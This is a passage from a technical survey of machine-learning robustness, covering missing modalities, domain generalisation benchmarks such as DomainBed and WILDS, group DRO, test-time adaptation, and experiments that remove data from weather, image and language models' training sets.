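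**Mixtures of experts** come closer to pattern submodels. The network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that assigns each of them a weight depending on the case and on which modalities are present. The prediction is

Σ *g*ₖ(*x*, *M*) *f*ₖ(*x*),

where *f*ₖ is the output of expert *k* and *g*ₖ its weight. Different patterns can use different experts, but they can also share some, so a rare pattern need not learn everything from its own few cases. With four modalities there are 15 patterns with at least one modality present. The difficulty is that the router also has to learn from few cases what to do with rare patterns, and it may send nearly everything to the same experts unless the training method prevents this.

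### Editing a finished model

Sui and colleagues propose instead to correct a model after training. Their method, Geodesic Unlearning, relies on a comparison between the model trained on both modalities and a text-only model of the same design. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W*, which one can factor as

*W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.

The leading columns of *V* are the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly. The researchers measured the average angle between these directions in the two models. In the model that lost 20.29 points, the angle was about 16° in a layer where text and image information meet, but under 2° in the final layer. Across all 27 combinations, larger angles went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after the researchers put the model families on a common scale.

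The correction has three steps:

1. Choose the layer where the angle is large and where, with the images missing, misclassified cases lie furthest on the wrong side of the boundary between classes.
2. Rotate its leading input directions part of the way towards those of the text-only model. If the angle is 16° and the developer chooses to go halfway, they turn by 8°.
3. Rebuild the matrix with the rotated directions, leaving the strengths in Σ, the output directions in *U* and the weaker directions as they were.

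In their experiments, this improved predictions without images, largely preserved accuracy when both modalities were present, and outperformed established methods for missing modalities. They also proved that the rotation gets as close as possible to the text-only directions for a given amount of change. This geometric result doesn't guarantee better predictions.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a harmful dependence than it looks. When images matter a lot for a task, training on them should change the weights more, and removing them should reduce performance more. Angles and losses would then rise together even if the model used the images sensibly. A more direct test would compare the angles with only the recoverable part of the loss.

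The method needs a text-only reference model, and in 26 of 27 combinations that model was already better on text alone than the model it is supposed to correct. A developer could therefore keep both models and switch to the text-only one whenever the image is missing. Editing avoids having to store and maintain a second model, which matters on a small device, but it should be compared with switching as well as with the uncorrected model.

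### Deleted values and values nobody recorded

Deleting a value lets researchers compare predictions with and without it, which they can't do when the value was never recorded. But they also choose why each value is missing. In most of these experiments, researchers deleted inputs at random or based on the inputs' values. In a hospital, whether a value is recorded often depends on a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient, which also predicts the outcome. Even the nine MNAR patterns in MissBench don't reproduce this, because the benchmark scores imputed values and has no outcome for the gaps to depend on.

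Studies of naturally incomplete tables suggest that some of these findings also hold there. Le Morvan and Varoquaux report that Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) compared methods on large health databases, and that Paterakis and colleagues (2024) did so on tables with both natural and simulated gaps. According to their report, both groups found that indicators improved predictions on natural gaps, and that no method was significantly better than filling gaps with a simple average and adding indicators. Neither study shows why the indicators helped. They may make the function easier to learn, as in the MCAR experiments, or they may provide information about the doctors' decisions, in which case missingness shift can remove the benefit.

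Deletion experiments can't reproduce some natural gaps. Someone who has never smoked, for example, has no true value for cigarettes per day at the age of starting, so there is no imputation error to measure. These benchmarks also usually use tables that were complete to begin with, because researchers need the true values to check the answers, and organisations that record everything may differ in other ways from those that don't.

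Missing modalities raise a similar problem. Deleting the picture from a social media post leaves text written to accompany a picture, perhaps just "look at this!" Someone who posts without a picture will probably describe the scene in words, so the experiment may overstate how much performance drops when pictures are missing. For a car's camera, it may understate the drop, because cameras tend to fail in heavy rain or after a collision, when the remaining sensors also work less well.

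A partial remedy is to copy real missingness patterns from incomplete records onto complete ones, which preserves which tests tend to be missing together. However, it loses any link between a patient's health and which of their tests are missing, because each pattern is copied onto a different patient's record.

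## Experiments that hold out whole domains

Researchers test how a model does on an unfamiliar kind of case by withholding a whole domain, such as every photograph from one camera, until training is over. Deletion experiments instead test the model on familiar kinds of case with less information about each.

### Training on some domains and testing on another

PACS, a widely used dataset, contains pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A researcher trains a model on three styles, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each style has been the test domain once. The score is the average of the four accuracies. In this task, called domain generalisation, the model may not train on anything from the test domain, not even the unlabelled pictures that domain adaptation allows.

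The baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss, ignoring which domain each case came from. Specialised methods use the domain information. They include invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group DRO, both described in the theory section, and CORAL, which adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different means or covariances in different domains.

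By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ERM under identical conditions on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They released the software as DomainBed, and many later studies use it.

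The table gives some of the average accuracies, in percent, and the results on Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is associated with its label, but the association differs in each domain.

| Method | All seven, settings chosen on training domains | All seven, settings chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, training domains | Colored MNIST, test domain |
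|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Much of the older methods' apparent advantage had come from comparisons with a weak baseline. Those methods might also have improved with the same changes, so the result doesn't prove them useless.

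### Why settings chosen on the test domain inflate scores

In the table, IRM scores lower than ERM when researchers choose settings on the training domains and higher when they choose them on the test domain. Nearly all of IRM's improvement comes from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM still averages 1.8 points lower than ERM.

Choosing a model on the test domain raises scores for two reasons. The first is luck. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher measures each on 500 test images, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 74% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly avoided this problem by choosing settings on a fifth of the test domain and scoring on the other four fifths.

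The second reason applies even with unlimited test images, because a developer with no data from the test domain could not have found the chosen settings, even though they really are the best for that domain. For IRM, the main setting is how strongly to penalise relations that differ between domains. On Colored MNIST, a strong penalty helps only because colour is misleading in the test domain, and a model that uses colour would score better on validation images from the training domains.

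Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. One legitimate rule is to leave out each training domain in turn and keep the settings that do best on the omitted domains. In their experiments, this did worse than ordinary validation (63.8% against 67.0% for ERM), but most of the difference again came from Colored MNIST. Another option is to reserve an additional domain for validation.

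### Gaps on real shifts

Most of the DomainBed datasets are somewhat artificial, since somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect cartoons to train on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that developers meet in practice, such as new hospitals and new cameras. They chose settings on an extra validation domain. For wildlife photographs, the training, validation and test images came from three different sets of cameras.

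A model trained on European wheat fields may find fewer of the wheat heads in North American images because it has never seen such fields, or because the wheat there grows more densely and is harder for any model. To separate these explanations, they trained a second model on images from both regions and tested it on North American images too. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without North American data, so most models could presumably have handled those images with suitable training.

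The table shows results on five of the ten datasets. The second column is the score of an ordinarily trained model without the shift, and the others are scores under the shift. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Task and shift | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
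| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The specialised methods clearly helped only on the toxic comments. That dataset contains no new domain, because the same demographic groups appear in training and testing, and its "no shift" score is the average over everyone. The tissue results are too noisy to rank the methods, because repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

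Koh and colleagues looked for datasets on which ordinary models fail, so the gaps in WILDS are also not typical of all real shifts. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable loss of performance, including some between product categories in customer reviews. WILDS therefore shows that large losses occur in realistic conditions, but not how often.

### Group robust training on Waterbirds

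Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made group DRO practical for large networks by keeping a weight for each group and updating it at every step:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × group's loss),

where η sets the speed. The network then learns more from groups with large weights.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under different kinds of regularisation.

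| Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings, both networks fit every training image perfectly, the problem noted in the theory section, but fail to generalise in the small groups. Strong regularisation prevents a perfect fit, so the network must misclassify some training images. With ordinary training, these errors fall on the rare group, because its 56 images hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, and with strong regularisation, what the network learns about the group also generalises better to new images.

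In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO without this extra regularisation raised the worst-group score by 17 points on Waterbirds but brought no gain on photographs of celebrities, where both methods scored 41.1%. Their statement that group DRO brings no improvement without the regularisation is therefore true of the celebrity photographs but not of Waterbirds.

Adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images gave a little more improvement. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,600. In a final comparison, with all settings tuned on validation data, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. Sampling equally often from every group, a much simpler method, reached 88.0%. However, on a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%),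 while group DRO reached 77.7%.

These large gains depend on knowing the misleading cue in advance and labelling it in the training data. Every test group also occurs in training. In DomainBed, the test domain is not a mixture of the training domains, so group DRO's guarantee does not apply, and group DRO did worse than ERM.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation makes altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. DomainBed crops images at random, flips them, shifts their colours and turns a tenth of them grey. A network can't rely on a colour that changes at random, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. Augmentation should help if the changes happen to remove a cue that differs between domains.

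The hospitals in the WILDS tumour dataset stain their tissue slightly differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on this dataset in *Accuracy on the Line*. Networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the held-out hospital. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range considerably but did not eliminate it.

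The choice of alteration matters because some features that differ between domains are useful. The background of a wildlife photograph identifies the camera, but it also shows the habitat. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Irena Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species, so the habitat stayed plausible. On tissue slides, they varied the stain colours. Such alterations beat the previous best results on three datasets by 3.2 to 15.2 points. But a developer needs to know what will change between domains to design them. Koh and colleagues cite a robustness method that helped on standard photographs but consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

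### Broad pretraining

Most image models start from a network already trained on a large, varied collection. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results on PACS for linear classifiers on top of such networks. The average accuracy was 87.6% with a small version of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and 96.1% with a large version. With a large version of CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, it was 98.6%, equal to the best specialised result. ERM scored 85.7% on the same dataset in DomainBed.

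The 2025 paper also tests a method that tells the classifier which domain a picture comes from. The method added 1.4 points with the small DINOv2 network and nothing with the large CLIP network, whose better pretraining had left little for it to correct.

Pretraining on the web helps mainly with things that are common on the web. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on two video tasks without training it on either. On HAC, which shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions, CLIP scored 91.1%. The best of the methods trained on two of these domains and tested on the third scored 71.0%. On EPIC-Kitchens, which contains videos that people filmed from head height while cooking, CLIP scored 33.0% and ERM scored 59.8%. Cartoons were almost certainly in CLIP's training data, so its HAC score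 is weak evidence of how well it would do on a domain it hasn't seen.

### Fine-tuning that preserves pretrained features

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained network to a new task by training it further on labelled examples. Developers usually replace the last layer with one with random weights, then train the whole network. At first, the random layer causes poorly directed updates to all the other layers. These updates change the features of images like those in the new training set, but may leave the features of other images as they were. The last layer then fits the changed features and works poorly on the unchanged ones.

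In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, published in 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared this with training only the last layer. On ten datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on familiar data and 7% less accurate on shifted data. Their remedy has two steps:

1. Train the last layer alone until it fits the pretrained features.
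2. Train the whole network from there.

Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network keeps the later corrections small, so the pretrained features change less. This two-step method was 1% more accurate than full fine-tuning alone on familiar data and 10% more accurate on shifted data. It only preserves features learned in pretraining, so it needs a pretrained network whose features already suit the new domain.

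### Averaging weights

Training moves a network's weights through many small steps, and the usual practice is to keep the last or best version. Weight averaging keeps the mean of the weights over many steps instead:

average = (1/*T*) (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + ... + *w*_*T*).

If a single weight jumps back and forth between 0.8 and 1.2, and the loss is (*w* − 1)², the loss is 0.04 at either value but zero at their average. In a large network, the averaged weights also tend to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A new domain shifts the loss function somewhat, and the loss may rise less from that shift if the region is flat. Averaging weights gives a single network that takes no more compute to run, unlike averaging the predictions of many networks.

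The best-known weight-averaging method for unseen domains is SWAD, which Junbum Cha and colleagues proposed in 2021. It averages the weights at every step from the point where validation loss stops improving until that loss starts to rise. They reported an average gain of 1.6 points over earlier methods on five of the DomainBed datasets. The gain is small, but larger than the differences between most methods in the original DomainBed comparison.

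### Adapting at test time

A deployed model receives inputs from the new domain, though without labels, and some methods use these to adjust it. Test-time training gives the network an extra task that needs no labels, such as detecting how far an image has been rotated, and trains it on that task with the new images. Tent, a method from 2021, instead minimises the entropy of the predictions,

−Σ *p* log *p*,

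on each batch of new cases. Entropy is high when a model is unsure. A prediction of 60% for one class and 40% for the other has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Tent also recalculates the averages that the network uses to centre its features, taking them from the new batch.

This recalculation can help or harm. In an invented example, a blood marker averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in well ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Half the training patients were ill, so the overall average was zero. The model subtracts the average and calls a patient ill if the result is positive, which is right for 97.7% of patients.

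At a second hospital, half the patients are again ill, but the machine adds 1 to every reading. The old model gets half of the well patients wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. Recalculating the average and subtracting it removes the extra 1 and restores accuracy to 97.7%. At a third hospital, the machine is correct but only 10% of patients are ill, so the average reading is −0.8. Subtracting this average moves the well patients from −1 to −0.2, close to the boundary. The model then wrongly calls about a third of them ill, and its accuracy falls from the 97.7% it would have had without the subtraction to 69%. The program can detect from unlabelled readings that the average has moved, but it cannot determine the cause from the average alone.

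Another problem with minimising entropy is that a model can reach zero entropy by confidently giving every case the same label. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, published in 2023, Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that adaptation can make a model worse when batches are small, mix several kinds of shift, or have unbalanced classes. All of these conditions are common in deployment; for example, a hospital that adapts a model to each patient as they arrive has a batch size of one.

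### Accuracy on the line

Many of these methods aim to improve accuracy on unseen domains, but Miller and colleagues found that this accuracy often rises with ordinary test accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. When they rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, paired with a later dataset made in a similar way. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

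The line is generally not the one on which both accuracies are equal. For example, suppose it is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − 0.5.

On the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data, models with 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data would have 78%, 87% and 97% on shifted data. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along this line but not off it. A method that raises accuracy on a new domain may therefore have improved the model in general, without any special effect on robustness. To claim such an effect, a researcher should show that the model lies above the line.

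Some datasets were exceptions. The tumour dataset had no clear line, with results at the new hospital ranging from 50% to 95%. For wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on other images followed a different line from those trained from scratch.

The theory section's hospital example suggests that this pattern isn't universal, so developers can't safely ignore unseen domains and just maximise ordinary accuracy. In that example, using the unstable inputs raised accuracy in training but ruined it at a new hospital. If a benchmark contained such a shift, and some models relied on the unstable inputs more than others, the models that did best on familiar data would do worst on new data.

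In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues used this to criticise the benchmarks. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in training but not in deployment. Under these conditions, the line disappears. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still show it, so they concluded that these are poor tests of such reliance. This is another possible explanation for ERM's success in DomainBed, since the mistakes that specialised methods were designed to prevent may rarely lower accuracy on its datasets.

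Earlier work supports this. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets have no deliberately added spurious cues, and that Waterbirds has such a cue but no unseen domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to medical data and reversed them in the test domain. Specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the cue was extremely strong, and ERM then did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods did far worse than a model trained without the cue.

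*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another exception to the pattern, in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be negatively correlated. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs include many irrelevant features. A network can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, and changes to the features in a new domain then disturb its predictions.

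The pattern and the criticisms of it can both be correct. For a change such as new photographs of the same ten kinds of object, a developer can reasonably choose the model with the best ordinary accuracy. But if a cue might reverse, as with the portable X-ray machine, the model with the best ordinary accuracy could be the one that relies most on that cue, so the developer needs a test set in which the cue is reversed.

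### What beats ordinary training now

Recent papers still report large gains over ERM. For example, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class from different domains, and reports an increase from 67.6 to 73.5 in one comparison. Such figures come from a method's own developers, and ERM's own score varies between papers. On TerraIncognita, a DomainBed dataset of wildlife photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 47.2% for ERM, *SAND-mask* (2021) gives 46.1%, and a new run in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives 49.0%.

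The 2026 paper also retested IB-ERM, a specialised method that adds a constraint that discards information to ordinary training (ERM). IB-ERM's published accuracy on TerraIncognita was 56.4%, about 10 points above the published baseline of 46.1%. When the same group ran both methods, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, IB-ERM was 1.5 points worse than ERM.

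MMDG-Bench, by Dong and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison under one protocol. It covers nine methods, including ERM, for data with several modalities such as video and sound. The researchers gave every method the same networks and data splits, tried its default settings and ten random alternatives, and validated only on the training domains. They trained 7,402 networks. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best specialised method for each shift and of a model trained on the target domain itself.

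| Shift | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Between humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at a new speed | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in another dataset | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

MOOSA gives the network extra tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the features of one modality from another and reassembling shuffled pieces. MBCD uses modality dropout and learns partly from a copy of itself with averaged weights.

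Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. This seems right for sentiment and for HAC, where the 2-point lead is less than twice its standard error over three runs. But it understates the 8-point gain on motor faults, and MOOSA beat ERM on all four shifts. However, the winners in the table are the methods with the highest test scores, which makes the specialised methods look better than they are, for the same reason that choosing settings on the test domain does. MBCD, the best method in the kitchens, came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM. None of the methods was reliable when a modality was missing in deployment.

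The advantage also depended on the network. When the researchers replaced the video and sound networks with newer transformer models, MOOSA fell below ERM both in the kitchens and on HAC, and MBCD's lead in the kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. The new networks raised ERM by 5.8 points on HAC, more than any specialised method had gained with the old ones, but lowered it by 3.8 points in the kitchens.

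The variety of training domains had a much larger effect. When the motor models were trained on only one speed, all nine methods had between 2% and 18% accuracy at one of the other speeds. Ordinary training on three speeds reached 77% at that speed, probably in part because some of the three were closer to it. An engineer who can record a motor at two more speeds should therefore do that before trying a specialised method.

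## Experiments on gaps in the training data of large models

CLIP had probably seen cartoons in training before it was tested on them, and any model trained on a large part of the web may also have seen the kind of data it is tested on. A researcher can hold out one hospital from a dataset of five, but usually can't say which kinds of image or problem are missing from billions of web pages. The most direct way to find out how a model does without a certain kind of data is to remove that data, train the model again and compare the results. This is expensive, so researchers have mostly done it with smaller models, or only for the last stage of training.

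### A weather model without major hurricanes

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They used data from 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. One version was trained on all of the data. For another, the researchers removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 (sustained winds of at least 178 km/h) worldwide. For two more, they removed these storms from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. They tested the models on Category 5 cyclones (at least 252 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

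All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any major storms could not forecast the Category 5 cyclones accurately. According to Sun, in the University of Chicago's account of the study, the model forecast that a storm was coming but always predicted a Category 2, the strongest kind left in its training data. A cyclone covers a tiny part of the globe, so a global average can easily hide this failure. Because the global scores were about equal, it is also unlikely that the model failed just because it had less data.

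The versions whose training data lacked major storms in only one ocean basin did better, with some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the region can be inferred from the inputs, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. FourCastNet could apparently apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

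A follow-up by Sun and colleagues, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), found a similar result for a real storm. The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought roughly twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecast it accurately eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere in the training data, and found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions, so this is weaker evidence than the FourCastNet experiment.

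Newer models can do well on cyclones when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their distribution of storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's, even after fine-tuning on more recent operational data. ERA5 tends to understate the peak winds of strong cyclones because its grid is too coarse, so a training set can include every storm and still not record accurately how strong the worst ones were.

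### Image models without paintings and sketches

When CLIP appeared in 2021, it lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture than earlier models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. In the terms of the previous section, it lay well above the line. It differed from those models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022):

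- the size of the training set;
- the variety of its images;
- the use of captions in training;
- the use of text descriptions of the classes at test time;
- the loss function, which rewards the network for matching each image with its own caption.

To separate the effect of captions from that of image variety, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr text for over 400,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A CLIP-style model trained on these photographs and their text was about as fragile as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Models trained on a more varied web collection were more robust, even without captions. They concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause and that the other four possible causes contributed little or nothing.

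This left two explanations. Varied images may teach a network what a dog looks like in general, or they may include sketches of dogs, which help with the sketches in the test. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to distinguish these in two studies. In the first, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024), they took LAION, a large public collection of web images with captions, and removed the images most similar to the test images until the closest remaining matches were no more similar than those in ImageNet. CLIP models trained on the rest did worse on some tests, but their overall performance stayed high.

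The second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), removed whole styles from the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to sort LAION images into natural photographs, renditions (such as paintings, sketches and cartoons) and ambiguous cases. This produced a set of about 57 million photographs and a set of about 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on mixed web images. The researchers concluded that web-scale training only makes models appear to generalise to new domains.

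The difference between the two studies makes sense, because a developer who deletes every near-copy of a test sketch of a dog still leaves thousands of other sketches in the training set, including some of dogs. Checking a training set for copies of test items therefore shows whether the model could have memorised answers, but not whether the domain was new to it. Still, "illusion" seems too strong, because styles in the training data explained much, but not all, of CLIP's performance on renditions. CLIP can recognise some drawn objects even when trained only on photographs.

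In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five image-text training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. This is a correlation, not the result of a removal experiment, but it persisted when the researchers controlled for how similar the training and test images were.

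### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so they usually start with a trained model and control only its further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

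Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and changed the rules for the test. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions, such as north, in training and with relative directions, such as left, in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives the success rates, in percent, under the changed rules.

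| Task | Before this training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved performance under rules absent from this training, and SFT reduced it every time. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model probably kept answering with compass directions, as every example had done, rather than forgetting how to navigate. Chu and colleagues also gave the RL models a short round of SFT first. Without it, the model did not follow the answer format well enough for RL to work.

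*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested that explanation on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. SFT models followed new instructions well when the instructions in their example prompts varied. Adding written-out reasoning to the example answers helped them with harder versions of the tasks, and SFT with both changes matched or beat RL. Much of the difference that Chu and colleagues found therefore seems to come from narrow example data rather than the training method. A developer who uses SFT can correct this by varying anything in the prompts that might change in deployment.

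*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also shows how much the form of the example answers matters. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Further training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 88.4 |
| SFT on question-answer pairs | 23.6 | 19.7 |
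| SFT with written-out reasoning | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| RL on the training questions | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| SFT on the test questions | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| RL on the test questions | 74.0 | 91.9 |

SFT made the model worse here even with the rules unchanged, and even when the researchers trained it on the test questions. Comparisons can't show much about distribution shift when SFT damages the model this badly.

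RL on the test questions, however, gave almost the same score as RL on the training questions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such benchmarks no longer measure generalisation. A simpler explanation may be that the training and test questions come from the same distribution, and that a reward for correct answers does not give the model an answer to copy. If RL mostly makes existing skills more reliable, training on either of two similar sets of questions should give similar results.

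### Reasoning further from the training data

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues tested whether this works on unfamiliar problems. They trained small models from scratch so that they knew everything in the training data. The main model had four layers and represented each piece of text with only 32 numbers.

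The tasks applied two kinds of rule to sequences of letters. One rule replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves letters around the sequence. For example, applying the first rule to ABCD gives NOPQ, and moving the first letter to the end then gives OPQN. The model has to write both steps. In this example, the two rules give the same result in either order, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps were correct, and the researchers also checked the steps.

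The model was right 100% of the time on combinations of rules from training, 0.01% of the time on a new combination of rules it already knew, and never on new rules. It also failed when the sequences were longer or shorter than in training. Fine-tuning on very few examples of the new combination quickly fixed its errors on that combination. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought imitates patterns from training and fails outside them.

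The experiment is clean, but the training data did little to make the model learn the rules separately. Two rules make four ordered pairs, and a model trained on three of them can fit the data perfectly by treating each pair as a single operation. A model that does this has learned nothing it can apply to the fourth pair.

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with existing models. They pooled 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, mostly mathematics but also health care questions, and used a program that turns each problem into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then did the following:

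1. Group the problems into clusters, and choose the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster as training data.
2. Sort the remaining problems into five groups by their distance from that centre.
3. Draw 80 test problems from each group.
4. Train a model on the 2,000 problems with RL, and compare its accuracy in each group with that of the original model.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

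| Distance from training data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

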